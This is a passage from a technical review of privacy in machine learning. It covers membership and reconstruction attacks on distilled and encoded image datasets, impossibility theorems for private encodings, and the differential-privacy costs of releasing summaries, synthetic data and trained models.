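Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DP-GENG*, attacked ordinary distribution matching as a baseline for their differentially private method. With 50 synthetic images per class and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 0.82% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.06% on CIFAR-100. Their private method brought both rates below 0.2%. If the owner initializes the synthetic images from 500 real CIFAR-10 images, those real images make up 1% of the data, so an average of 0.82% could mean a slight risk for every member or the exposure of most of those 500 images.

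Medical researchers still describe distillation without such a guarantee as private. *High-Order Progressive Trajectory Matching for Medical Image Dataset Distillation* (Dong, Bian and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a way to share medical images "while preserving privacy". Zhao and Zhang's MTT images show why the images released by any method of this family need checking, particularly if the owner starts from real scans.

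Razi, Chalapathi and Hassija propose a defence that combines a diffusion model with distribution matching in *Reconstruction resilient privacy-aware dataset distillation using feature distribution matching technique*. They tested it on images for detecting pneumonia, Covid-19 and brain tumours, and report better accuracy and privacy than existing distillation methods. They ran membership and attribute tests, and also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. They treat a poor likeness between the rebuilt and original images as a sign of lower risk. But a lack of resemblance does not show that membership is hidden, which is also true of the distilled faces in *Privacy for Free*.

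The same problem affects tests of hospital records. Like the 2023 study of condensed health records, Thakur and colleagues found that the synthetic patients were further from real patients than real patients were from one another. They took this as a sign that the method had not memorised anyone. To detect membership, they would also need to test whether the synthetic patients are closer to people in the dataset than to similar people outside it.

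An attack can also fail because researchers ran it on the wrong model. *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) claims "strong privacy protection" for synthetic transactions partly because a membership attack scored an AUC of 0.502, about the same as guessing. According to the paper, however, the attacked model was a random forest trained on the full set of real transactions, so the result cannot show that the synthetic data protect anyone. If the attack could not find members even in a model trained directly on their records, it was probably too weak to be a useful test. The paper also reports that the attack separated real training records from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.875. This shows that the two kinds of record differ, but a membership test needs to compare real members with real non-members.

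### What a convincing test would include

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 scans and wants to know whether a distilled set would expose its patients. It should first divide the patients at random into two groups and distil only one group's scans. Members and non-members then come from the same scanners, years and clinics, and each patient's scans stay in one group. The hospital would then use a blind model trained on another hospital's data to check for any remaining difference between the groups.

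The hospital also needs to check that its attack can succeed. It could test the attack on a model trained directly on the scans, and on a synthetic set that includes copies of a few patients' scans. If the attack misses those patients, its failure on the real release is only weak evidence that the release protects privacy.

The test should cover both the synthetic images and models trained on them. One way is to distil the data many times, with and without a chosen patient, and train a classifier to tell which synthetic sets came from data that included the patient. The attacker should know the distillation method. The hospital should report separate results for starting images, patients with rare diagnoses, and scans with unusual or wrong labels. For reconstruction, it should check whether recovered images are closer to members' scans than to those of comparable non-members.

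The number of non-members limits how low a false-positive rate the hospital can measure. With 500 non-members, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.2%, which already exceeds a limit of 0.1%. Repeating the distillation is the slowest part. In Zhao and Zhang's study, trajectory matching from public images took about 40 times as long as ordinary training, so 32 repetitions would take about as long as training 1,300 ordinary models.

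## What no useful encoding can hide

Breaking one scheme proves little about the next, so after each attack described so far, a designer could hope that a deeper network or another round of shuffling would solve the problem. Alongside their attack on InstaHide, Carlini and colleagues therefore asked whether any encoding can let others train an accurate model and still hide the records that went into it.

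Under their broad definition of an encoding, the owner of a dataset S applies some procedure E, which may involve random choices, and publishes the result, E(S). Anyone can then run a learning algorithm on E(S). The definition covers blended images, secret encoders, digests and distilled datasets, and even an owner who trains a model in private and publishes only the model. The question concerns encodings that fall between publishing S unchanged, which hides nothing, and publishing a blank file, from which nothing can be learned.

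### The distinguishing game

The theorems are about a restricted kind of distinguishing attack. The attacker names a task, such as detecting pneumonia. The two candidate scans must have the same correct label for that task, and all the other scans in the dataset must be correctly labelled too.

The designers of secret encoders object to standards borrowed from cryptography. Their objection is fair for full encryption but weak against the distinguishing game. Yala and colleagues and Esfahanizadeh and colleagues both call hiding everything "overkill", because the labels are public and the task already reveals a lot. For example, anyone who hears that a dataset contains chest X-rays can guess that most of them show 24 ribs. But the two scans in the distinguishing game have the same label and both show ribs, so the attacker can win only by learning something that the label and the task do not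 reveal, which is the kind of information the designers want to hide.

Carlini and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the probability of a correct guess minus one half, but their proofs bound how much more often the attacker names a scan when it is in the data than when it isn't. This second quantity is twice the first. It equals 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, the measure used earlier in this report. One of their bounds can come close to 0.99, while a probability minus one half cannot exceed 0.5, so the figures below use the larger measure.

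### Every useful summary reveals a little

The most general theorem covers all dataset encodings. Suppose a learner can use the encoding to reach at least 51% accuracy on ordinary, unencoded records, and fails to do so with probability at most δ. For a dataset of n records, some attacker then has an advantage of at least

(0.99 − 2δ) / 3n.

The attack takes about as long as training one model.

The proof starts with two datasets that are easy to tell apart. In one, the label 1 means pneumonia, and in the other it means no pneumonia. A model trained on a useful encoding has to be able to learn which meaning applies, so the attacker trains a model on the release and tests it on new scans. The proof uses 1,000 test scans, too few to recognise 51% accuracy reliably, but the attacker can use as many as they like, and about 17,000 would be enough.

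So far the attacker has not won the game, because the two datasets have opposite labels. Carlini and colleagues connect them through two others. Suppose that half the patients are women and half have pneumonia, and that the two are unrelated. The four datasets are:

1. all patients, with label 1 for pneumonia;
2. only women with pneumonia, labelled 1, and men without it, labelled 0;
3. only women without pneumonia, labelled 1, and men with it, labelled 0;
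4. all patients, with label 1 for no pneumonia.

The owner can turn each dataset into the next by replacing one scan at a time with another that has the same label. From the first dataset to the second, every label is the correct answer to "does this patient have pneumonia?" From the second to the third, the question is "is this patient a woman?", and from the third to the fourth, it is "is this patient free of pneumonia?" Each replacement therefore follows the rules of the game. The chain takes at most 3n replacements, during which the attacker's test goes from almost always outputting "pneumonia" to almost never doing so. At least one replacement must account for at least 1/(3n) of that change, and the attacker plays the game with the two scans swapped in that step.

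With 5,000 records and δ close to zero, the attacker's guaranteed advantage is 0.99/15,000, or about 0.000066. The attacker is right 50.0033% of the time, about three more correct guesses per 100,000 than chance. This rules out the kind of security that encryption offers, where an attacker's advantage must shrink faster than any power of 1/n, but it doesn't rule out practical privacy. Differential privacy with ε = 0.1, a strong guarantee, allows an advantage about 750 times as large.

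For very simple tasks, an owner can come fairly close to this minimum. Suppose everyone already has a perfect pneumonia detector and needs to learn only whether label 1 means pneumonia. The owner counts how many of the 5,000 labels agree with the detector, which is either all or none, and adds random noise that is typically a few hundred in size. The noisy count gives the right answer 99.7% of the time and limits any attacker's advantage to about 0.001. The theorem therefore shows that some leakage is unavoidable, but it gives almost no information about how much a particular scheme leaks.

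The theorem also applies to every method of learning from data, including differentially private training, so it gives no reason to prefer one method over another. It requires the encoding to work for more than one task. Carlini and colleagues state on their paper's poster that an encoding that can teach two distinct functions is not "strongly private". If there were only one possible task, the learner could ignore the data and output the answer. Similarly, an encoder that already had a rule for recognising pneumonia could publish that rule and keep every patient's data hidden.

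### Encodings that serve many tasks

The leak is much larger when the owner encodes each record separately and the same encoding supports many different tasks. In this setting, the attacker sees one encoding and must decide which of two patients it came from.

Suppose patients A and B both have pneumonia, and the attacker knows the answers to six other questions about each. The attacker encodes other scans with known answers and trains a classifier for each question. The last row of the table shows the six classifiers' outputs for the released encoding.

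| | Woman | Over 60 | Smoker | Pacemaker | Enlarged heart | Broken rib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Patient B | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Classifiers | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

The attacker uses the same classifiers that make the encoding useful. Their answers match A on five questions and B on two, so the attacker picks A. Only the three questions on which the patients differ help tell them apart. If each classifier is right on 90% of encodings and their errors are independent, the majority of the answers to those three questions points to the right patient 97% of the time.

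To state this in general, Carlini and colleagues call a collection of tasks rich if it separates people well. Take any fixed list of yes-or-no answers. At least 99% of random records must differ from the list on at least a share γ of the questions. If the classifiers have an average error rate of r on encoded records, the attacker's advantage is at least

0.99 − r/γ.

In the proof, the attacker guesses "A" whenever the classifiers' answers differ from A's true answers on a share of the questions smaller than γ. If the encoding came from A, the classifiers are wrong on a share r of the questions on average, so they are wrong on a share γ or more at most r/γ of the time. If the encoding came from B, the classifiers' answers differ from A's true answers on at least a share γ of the questions 99% of the time. Unlike the six-question example, this proof does not require the classifiers' errors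 to be independent.

If the questions are unrelated and half the patients would answer "yes" to each, γ can be 0.25 with 20 questions and 0.41 with 200. The next table gives the share of correct guesses that the theorem guarantees.

| Error rate on encoded records | Correct guesses, 20 tasks | Correct guesses, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 79.5% | 87.3% |
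| 25% | no guarantee | 69.0% |

These numbers do not shrink as the dataset grows, so a hospital cannot hide a patient by adding more patients. The 25% row is relevant to encodings that blend two private images, whose labels agree about half the time. Even a classifier that reads the blend perfectly can then predict one image's label only about 75% of the time. Blending more private images lowers this accuracy and weakens the theorem's guarantee, but some leakage remains as long as the number of blended images is fixed.

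Real medical questions separate people less well than the theorem assumes. Many diagnoses are rare, and many occur together, so most patients may have nearly the same answers to 20 such questions. But general-purpose embeddings support far more than 20 tasks. The brain-scan embeddings described earlier fit the theorem well, since they both revealed patients' sex and identified the patients.

The attacker must also be able to run the encoder on other records. This is easy with a public embedding network or with InstaHide, whose procedure is public. With NeuraCrypt, the attacker would have to get the hospital to encode chosen scans under its secret key, or recover the key first. The general theorem about dataset encodings does not apply to NeuraCrypt either, because a model trained on its encodings does not work on ordinary X-rays. A secret key can therefore make the theorems inapplicable to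 a scheme, although NeuraCrypt's key did not stop the matching attack.

### Encodings made for a single task

An owner could respond with a separate encoding for each task, so that the encoding for pneumonia reveals nothing about age or sex. In the extreme case, the encoder replaces every scan with its correct label, "pneumonia" or "healthy". Any two scans with the same label then have identical encodings, so nobody can do better than guessing in the distinguishing game. A model that repeats its input is always right. This encoding gives both perfect privacy and perfect accuracy, so no one can prove that combination impossible.

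Such an encoder is hard to make. If the hospital copies the labels from its records, it releases thousands of lines that pair "pneumonia" with "pneumonia", from which nobody can learn to read a scan. To be useful for new patients, the encoder has to find the label from the scan alone, so it must already be a perfect classifier.

Yala and colleagues reached the same limit with their ideal scheme, which secretly shuffles all possible X-rays within each diagnosis. Shuffling them without regard to diagnosis would be just as private, but a model could learn nothing from the result. Choosing from only some of the possible shuffles can expose a patient. In one of their examples, two of the five possible images are positive and three are negative. The hospital holds images 2, 3 and 4, and picks one of only six secret shuffles. Three of those shuffles are consistent with the release, and image 4 is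 in the hospital's data under all three, so the attacker is certain that the hospital holds it. If the hospital had chosen from all 12 shuffles that keep positives and negatives apart, six different datasets would have remained equally likely, and the attacker could not have been certain of any image.

Carlini and colleagues prove a similar result for every single-task encoding. Let r be a model's error rate on encoded records, for positive and negative records alike, and let τ be any number between 0 and 1. Then either an attacker can win the distinguishing game with an advantage of at least ½ − r − τ, or anyone who can run the encoder can efficiently build a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − τ.

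The proof builds a candidate classifier by taking a majority vote over many random encodings of a scan, as in the argument against NeuraCrypt's ideal scheme, and shows that any failure of this classifier gives an attack. For τ = 5%, the proof uses about 24,000 encodings per scan. If the model is right on clearly more than half of a scan's possible encodings, the vote will almost certainly be right.

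The vote can fail only on scans whose encodings the model misclassifies at least about half the time. If such difficult scans are rare, the vote is the near-perfect classifier. If they are common enough to push the vote's error above τ, the attacker looks for a difficult scan and an ordinary scan with the same label. With τ = 5%, finding them takes about 3,200 random pairs on average. The attacker then plays the game with these two scans and runs the model on the released encoding. The attacker guesses that the encoding came from the ordinary scan if the model labels it correctly, and from the difficult scan otherwise.

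If r and τ are both 5%, the advantage is at least 0.4, so the attacker is right at least 70% of the time unless a 95% accurate classifier is available. If nobody can learn the task to 95% accuracy from the available data, an encoding that defeats this attack can support at most about 55% accuracy on encoded records, hardly better than a coin toss. If the task is easy enough for a near-perfect classifier, the theorem allows a private encoding, but the owner has little reason to ask others to train a model.

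The attack works on scans that are hard for the model to read. These are likely to include scans of patients with unusual anatomy or an atypical form of a disease, so the risk may again fall mostly on unusual people.

### What a server can do with one message

Another definition of privacy comes from cryptography. In secure multiparty computation, organisations that train a model together exchange messages and learn nothing about one another's data beyond what the final result reveals. No encoding can meet this standard for a useful task unless the participants trust whoever runs the training. Carlini and colleagues take the argument for this limit from cryptographic work published in 2011.

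Suppose hospitals A and B each send one encoded dataset to a server, which trains a model on both. The server can then invent a third dataset, encode it, and train another model on that encoding and A's. A has already sent its only message, so it can't notice or object. The server can repeat this any number of times, although A agreed to only one model.

Even a yes-or-no result can reveal an exact count. Suppose the agreed result is only whether more than half of all the patients responded to a drug, and 37 of A's 100 patients did. The server combines A's encoding with invented groups of 100 patients, increasing the number of invented responders each time. The answer changes from no to yes at 64, when the total reaches 101 out of 200, so the server learns that A had exactly 37. In training, the server could combine A's encoding with data that contain no cases of a certain rare disease, so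 any information about that disease in the resulting model would come from A's patients.

A secret key does not prevent this if the scheme lets hospitals use different keys, as NeuraCrypt does. The server can generate its own key and pose as another hospital. Protocols that do prevent it need more than one round of messages, so that A takes part each time anyone computes a result.

The argument is less of an objection for a hospital that publishes encoded scans for open research, because the release is meant to let others combine the data and train new models. It does show that the hospital cannot judge privacy by the one model it has in mind. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the analysis has to measure what each encoded dataset reveals by itself. One advantage is that if an encoding reveals very little, dishonest participants cannot make it reveal more, because the owner computes it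 alone.

Even a protocol that hides everything from the server does not limit what the final model reveals. *Order-Revealing Encryption and the Hardness of Private Learning* (2015) studies a learner that sees only encrypted examples and learns nothing about them except their order. This learner can still produce a classifier that depends heavily on a few people's records. According to the paper, these results suggest that learning from encrypted data may conflict with differential privacy.

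### What the theorems leave open

An encoding can lose a distinguishing game without allowing anyone to rebuild a record. If a hospital published only the answers to the six questions about patients A and B, an attacker could easily tell the two apart, but six yes-or-no answers cannot contain a whole scan. Carlini and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out encodings that resist reconstruction. Their recovery of InstaHide's images was a separate, practical result. A general theorem about reconstruction would also have to define how close a copy must be to count as a reconstruction, which depends on the kind of data.

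Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information*, pursue this weaker goal. They argue that differential privacy damages the usefulness of individually encoded records too much, because it requires any two inputs to have nearly indistinguishable encodings. Instead, they add random noise to the encoder's output and calculate how well any attacker could rebuild the input. Their bound on the average squared error per pixel is

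error ≥ 1 / (F + J).

F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the input affects the probabilities of different encodings. More noise makes F smaller. J measures how much the attacker already knows about what the inputs look like.

For example, suppose each pixel varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who always guesses the average has an average squared error of 0.0025, and for bell-shaped data J is 1/0.0025, or 400. If the owner adds enough noise to make F equal to 400, no attack can have an average squared error below 0.00125, half that of guessing the average. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the encoder except the noise.

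With real images, the owner has to estimate J, and the estimate can be wrong. In one test by Maeng and colleagues on CIFAR-10 photographs, an attack rebuilt images more accurately than the calculated limit allowed, which they attribute to smoothing the images too little before estimating J. The bound is also an average over all records, so one unusual record may be easier to rebuild. Even when the pixel error is large, an attacker can still infer a patient's sex or match the encoding to a known scan.

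A second approach lets the owner choose which inference to prevent. *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization* (Xiao and Devadas, 2025) describes a guarantee called PAC ("probably approximately correct") Privacy. The owner first defines what would count as a successful attack, such as estimating someone's salary to within 1,000, and how often an attacker may succeed. The owner then draws many random datasets from a large pool, encodes each one, and measures how much the outputs vary. An algorithm uses this variation to calculate how much noise to add. The owner does not need to analyse the encoder mathematically, which is often impossible for a neural network.

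Xiao and colleagues applied this to the kinds of transformation that had failed without noise, including blending records, shuffling them and multiplying them by a secret matrix. Their proof that useful encodings cannot have cryptographic security still applies. But with noise added, they could calculate limits on reconstruction and membership inference for these methods, with a better balance of privacy and usefulness than earlier ways of calculating them.

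PAC Privacy avoids the impossibility results by offering a weaker guarantee. It assumes that the owner's data are a random draw from the pool, and it limits the attacker's average success over such draws. In the distinguishing game, by contrast, the attacker chooses the two records and can single out the most exposed patient. Differential privacy protects even that patient. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out only a useful summary with no leakage at all.

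## Adding a provable guarantee to shared summaries

An owner can make an average differentially private by limiting how much any one record can change it, then adding enough random noise to mask a change of that size.

The owner starts by clipping, which means shortening any feature vector longer than 1 to a length of exactly 1. Replacing one record then moves an average of n vectors by at most 2/n, which happens when the new vector points the opposite way to the old one. Specialists call this largest possible change the sensitivity. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard formula for Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, which holds for ε below 1:

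standard deviation of the noise = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has to be 9.69 times the sensitivity.

| Records in the average | Sensitivity | Noise added to each number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0019 |

A vector of 256 numbers, the size of a FedDig digest, has entries of about 0.06 when its length is 1. For an average of four records, the noise on each number is nearly 80 times that. The noise is still three times as large as the entries for 100 records, and becomes small relative to them only with several thousand.

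By these figures, mixing only a few records hides little. Each record in a four-record average supplies a quarter of it, and enough noise to mask that quarter also destroys the rest. If the owner releases the average with little or no noise, that quarter stays exposed.

Releasing many small averages instead of one large one also makes the overall average noisier than it needs to be. Suppose a hospital makes 250 digests from 1,000 scans, four scans in each, and adds noise of 4.8 to every digest. Averaging all 250 digests reduces the noise to about 0.31. If the hospital had averaged all 1,000 scans and added noise once, the noise would have been 0.019 for the same guarantee.

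### Repeated releases

The simplest rule for combining the guarantees of several releases is to add up their ε values and their δ values. A hospital that publishes ten averages of the same patients' records, each with ε = 0.5, can promise ε = 5 overall.

This rule is too pessimistic for Gaussian noise. Shi and colleagues use a more exact one, based on the ratio of the sensitivity to the noise, which they call μ. Several releases combine as

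μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …),

and a second formula converts the total back to ε. Ten releases then have an ε of about 1.2 instead of 5, and 100 releases have about 4.5 instead of 50. The loss still accumulates. To stay at ε = 0.5 over 100 releases, the hospital would need ten times as much noise in each.

If the hospital publishes the same 100-record average 100 times with fresh noise each time, anyone can average the copies and cut the noise from 0.19 to 0.019. Releasing one noisy average for everyone to reuse is better, because reuse causes no further privacy loss.

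A privacy guarantee holds only if its proof is correct. FedDig's noise was thousands of times too small because its designers used the wrong sensitivity. Mokhtari and colleagues say mistakes in such proofs are "notoriously easy" to make, and they mark every result on their public leaderboard of private image classifiers as unverified until someone has checked it. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) corrects the privacy analysis of variants of DP-SGD, the most widely used private training method.

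### Noise on mixed images

Mixing records without adding noise does not normally satisfy differential privacy. An attacker who knows every record but one can check whether a blend could have come from the known records alone. If it could not, the blend must contain the remaining record. Lee and colleagues' remark that random mixtures are differentially private under mild assumptions therefore holds only if there is some further source of randomness. In related work from 2019, Lee and other researchers added Gaussian noise to the mixtures.

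Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, kept InstaHide's mixing but replaced the sign flips with noise. The owner averages k randomly chosen records with equal weights and adds Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise and more frequent extreme values. The proof assumes that any two records differ by at most 1 in total, summed over all their numbers. Since each record has a weight of 1/k, it can move a blend by at most 1/k. For T blends with noise of scale σ,

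ε ≤ T / (kσ).

With the same noise, a single blend of four records has a quarter of the ε that one record would have. Borgnia and colleagues describe the guarantee from blending k records as at least k times stronger than that from noise alone.

That advantage disappears when the owner releases a whole training set. If there are as many blends as records, each record goes into k blends on average. The k-fold privacy gain per blend and the k-fold increase in use cancel out, which leaves ε = 1/σ. The owner could get the same guarantee by adding the same noise to every record and releasing each one once. The theorem's more exact formula accounts for most blends leaving out any given record, but for a full training set it never gives an ε below 1/σ. With Gaussian noise, some benefit would remain, because the privacy loss from k blends grows only with the square root of k.

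The noise in the experiments was also far too weak for a useful guarantee. For 50,000 four-way blends of CIFAR-10 images and noise of 16/255, one of the levels tested, the exact formula gives an ε of about 210. Even that figure assumes that two records differ by at most 1 in total, whereas two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels can differ by up to 3,072 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Borgnia and colleagues instead wanted to stop data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and they measured how often poisoning succeeded. Noise of 16/255 combined with a related technique, MaxUp, stopped even an attacker who had adapted to the defence. They did not test any attacks on the privacy of the blended images.

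Oh and colleagues calculate the privacy guarantee that added noise provides in CutMix, their method of combining patches of features from several participants in split learning, and compare it with mixup of the same features. With ten participants contributing equally, mixup scales each participant's features down to a tenth of their size, while CutMix keeps a tenth of each participant's patches at full size. The privacy loss depends on the squared size of what each participant sends, so for the same noise, mixup reduces the loss from the features by a factor of 100 and CutMix by only a factor of ten. However, CutMix was more accurate than mixup at every noise level tested.

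The theorem covers only one message, but training involves many. Oh and colleagues also point out that labels can leak through the gradients sent back during training, which their guarantee does not cover. Their values of ε look too low, because ε grows in proportion to how many numbers a participant's features contain. They count 20, but the features consist of 64 patches with at least one number each.

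### Private digests and distilled datasets

Distribution matching is well suited to a provable guarantee because it already works with averages over whole classes, and large averages need little noise. Zheng and Li's method clips the features of each private image, averages them and adds noise before matching. However, it draws a new noisy average each time it adjusts the synthetic images, so a longer optimisation needs more noise.

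Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*, separate the two stages. The owner first makes and stores 10,000 noisy averages per class, each with a different random network. The owner then adjusts the synthetic images for 200,000 steps, reusing the stored averages without further privacy loss.

They also reduce the number of values that need noise. They use images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to find the 500 of 2,048 directions in which the features vary most, and discard the rest. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 and 50 images per class, reusing the averages raised accuracy from 45.7% to 51.0%, and keeping only the 500 directions raised it to 52.3%. With ε = 10, discarding directions made no difference because there was little noise left to avoid.

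The starting images were the main source of leakage in ordinary distillation, so Shi and colleagues replace them with synthetic images that have a differential privacy guarantee, made by a generator pretrained on public images. They also use these images to train the feature-extraction networks, without further privacy loss. Only two later steps use the private data: matching noisy class averages, and training a model that keeps each synthetic image within its class.

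| Method (CIFAR-10, 50 synthetic images per class) | Accuracy at ε = 1 (%) | Accuracy at ε = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Li | 42.6 | 53.9 |
| Zheng, Dasu and colleagues | 52.3 | 61.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 55.9 | 65.5 |

Ordinary distribution matching, with no guarantee, reached 63.0% in Shi and colleagues' tests. Their private method beats it at ε = 10, but with the help of a pretrained generator. The result also depends heavily on how the owner divides the privacy budget between the steps. At an overall ε of 10, different divisions gave between 57.2% and 65.5%.

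Privacy lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-100. Shi and colleagues reported 25.9% accuracy at ε = 1 and 32.3% at ε = 10, compared with 43.6% for ordinary distribution matching. They attribute this to the smaller classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so a class average needs ten times as much noise. A hospital with 30 patients in a diagnostic group would need far more noise still.

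Owners can also release private synthetic data without condensing it. *From Easy to Hard* (2025) first trains an image generator on noisy averages of the private images. On handwritten digits and clothing, this worked much better than two methods that rely on public photographs, which look nothing like the private data. Its successor, *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), found that at ε = 1, public images improved the synthetic pictures of faces and of tissue under the microscope, but lowered accuracy on digits from 97.3% to 95.3%. *DPImageBench* (2025), a comparison of many such generators, also found a method whose accuracy fell by 8.2% after pretraining.

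A model trained on a summary can compete with one trained privately on the original data. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) clusters the embeddings of private images and releases synthetic embeddings with a provable privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10 and a set of tissue images, a small two-layer network trained on the synthetic embeddings was more accurate than previous private methods, including those that train directly on the private data.

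Protecting each image separately is harder. The usual standard is local differential privacy, under which any two images must have similar chances of producing any given output. Because each image is released without being combined with others, the formula above would require noise of about 19 on every number. *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (2026) instead builds the randomness into a compression method and trains a classifier on the compressed images.

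Its experiment used a public diffusion model for compression, and that model had been trained on the CIFAR-10 training images. If the researchers had used the same images as the "private" data, information about them would have entered through the model, which the guarantee doesn't cover, so they used the CIFAR-10 test images instead. This problem affects many private methods. A hospital that builds on a public generator, for example, needs to know that none of its own scans were used to train it.

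### Guarantees against narrower attacks

Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every record but one and wants only to detect whether that one is included. Owners who find that its noise makes the data less useful than they need can choose a guarantee that assumes a weaker attacker or prevents only a more ambitious attack.

The Fisher-information bound of Maeng and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows everything about the encoder except the noise, and that the owner has correctly estimated what else the attacker knows. A release can satisfy this bound and still fail completely in the distinguishing game. Suppose the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, which gives the same bound as in the earlier example. Two candidate images that differ by 0.05 at every pixel are then 55 standard deviations of the noise apart, so an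 attacker who has both will practically always know which one the owner released.

PAC Privacy limits an attacker's average success over random draws of the private records. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) applies it to the case where the owner keeps the model and publishes only noisy answers. On CIFAR-10, these answers were 87.79% accurate, with a limit of 2⁻³² (about one four-billionth) on the information each could reveal.

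The owner can then train a model for release on those answers. In one test, the private model labelled the 210,000 ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10, and a student model learned from the labels. The labels were 58.66% accurate, because these pictures differ from the private ones, but the student still did well on CIFAR-10. If the information limits add up over all 210,000 answers, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the private training data can reach at most about 50.5% on average.

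Other researchers keep the noise of differential privacy but calculate how much it limits reconstruction. In the worst case, the attacker can redesign the model, knows all the other records and has a list of candidates that includes the true one. *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the noise equals the largest contribution one record can make. For a single release, this corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. With ten candidates, this attacker picks the right one at most 38.9% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. With 100,000 candidates, the limit is 0.1%.

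Ziller and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic, since someone who already has the target image has little reason to reconstruct it. Theirs can still redesign the model, so that the gradient is simply a copy of the private image, but knows nothing about the image except its size. Clipping and noise then turn the copy into a dim, grainy picture. For an image of N pixel values and noise σ times the clipping limit, the expected correlation with the original is at most

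√(1 / (1 + Nσ²)).

With 1,000 values and σ = 1, this limit is 3.2%. Repetition weakens the protection here too. If the attacker averages ten noisy copies of the same image, the limit rises to 10%, and with 100,000 copies it rises to 99.5%. In the worst case, ten copies raise the attacker's chance of picking the right image from ten candidates to 97%.

Most real attackers know something in between. Someone attacking a hospital, for example, knows what a chest X-ray looks like. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker this kind of knowledge through a diffusion model, which removes the noise. The paper found that this knowledge strongly affects how much an attacker recovers, and neither of the two bounds above predicts its effect well. The attack works better the more closely the diffusion model's training images resemble the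 private ones. At some noise levels, the recovered image lacks the details of a face but still shows general attributes of the person.

A data owner could use such an attack to show non-technical colleagues what it recovers at a given ε. The attack cannot replace a provable bound, because a better image model may recover more from the same release.

### What private training costs now

In 2020, the InstaHide paper reported about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its method, compared with 72.0% for differentially private training. That gap was a large part of the case for sharing summaries without a provable guarantee.

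The usual private training method, DP-SGD, applies the clipped average described above to gradients. At each step, the owner computes a separate gradient for every example in a random batch, shortens any that are too long, adds them up, adds noise and divides by the batch size. Large batches help for the same reason that large digests do. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026) measured the strength of the true gradient relative to the noise at ε = 4. When the batch size increased from 256 to 4,096, this ratio rose from 0.06 to 1.75 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.05 to 0.20 on the harder CIFAR-100.

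Better use of large batches, and especially pretraining on public images, have changed the comparison since 2020. The table gives some of the best published results for full differential privacy. The medical rows show AUC instead of accuracy.

| Private data | Other images used | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.4 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet | none | – | 39.2 |
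| ImageNet | about four billion photographs | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | none | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | a larger version of ImageNet | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | none | 63.7 | 67.4 |
| Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | ImageNet | 69.3 | 80.8 |

Private training on ordinary photographs no longer loses too much accuracy if the owner can start from a public model. At ε = 1, a private CIFAR-10 classifier pretrained on ImageNet is more accurate than InstaHide was, although the comparison somewhat favors private training because InstaHide's models had no pretraining. Google DeepMind (2022) described its private model's 86.7% accuracy on ImageNet as almost closing the gap with the best non-private result.

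Without other images, training with a provable guarantee still greatly reduces accuracy. InstaHide's designers reported 77.4% for ordinary training on ImageNet. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) lists 39.2% as the best ImageNet accuracy from scratch at ε = 8, up from 32.4% for DP-SGD in 2022. Shanmugam and colleagues instead credit the best reported result to DiSK, a method that filters out noise over successive training steps.

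A recent result on CIFAR-10 looks like a large exception, but its guarantee covers the images and not their labels. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reaches 82.96% accuracy when training from scratch at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. Leaving the labels unprotected may suit an owner whose labels are harmless, but not a hospital whose labels are diagnoses.

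Medical images also benefit less from techniques that work on everyday photographs. Mokhtari and colleagues took the techniques that had raised private accuracy on CIFAR-10, tested them on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and found that several gave no consistent improvement. For example, training on several altered copies of each image generally helped with the X-rays but not with the retinal photographs. A large public model that classified CIFAR-10 well without further training did no better than guessing on the retinal photographs.

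The loss in the last row of the table has more than one cause. The same pretrained network reached an AUC of 83.6 on retinal photographs without privacy protection, so the guarantee at ε = 8 lowered its AUC by about three points. The best non-private system reached 95.1. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from the choice of network and training, and private methods may be able to close some of it.

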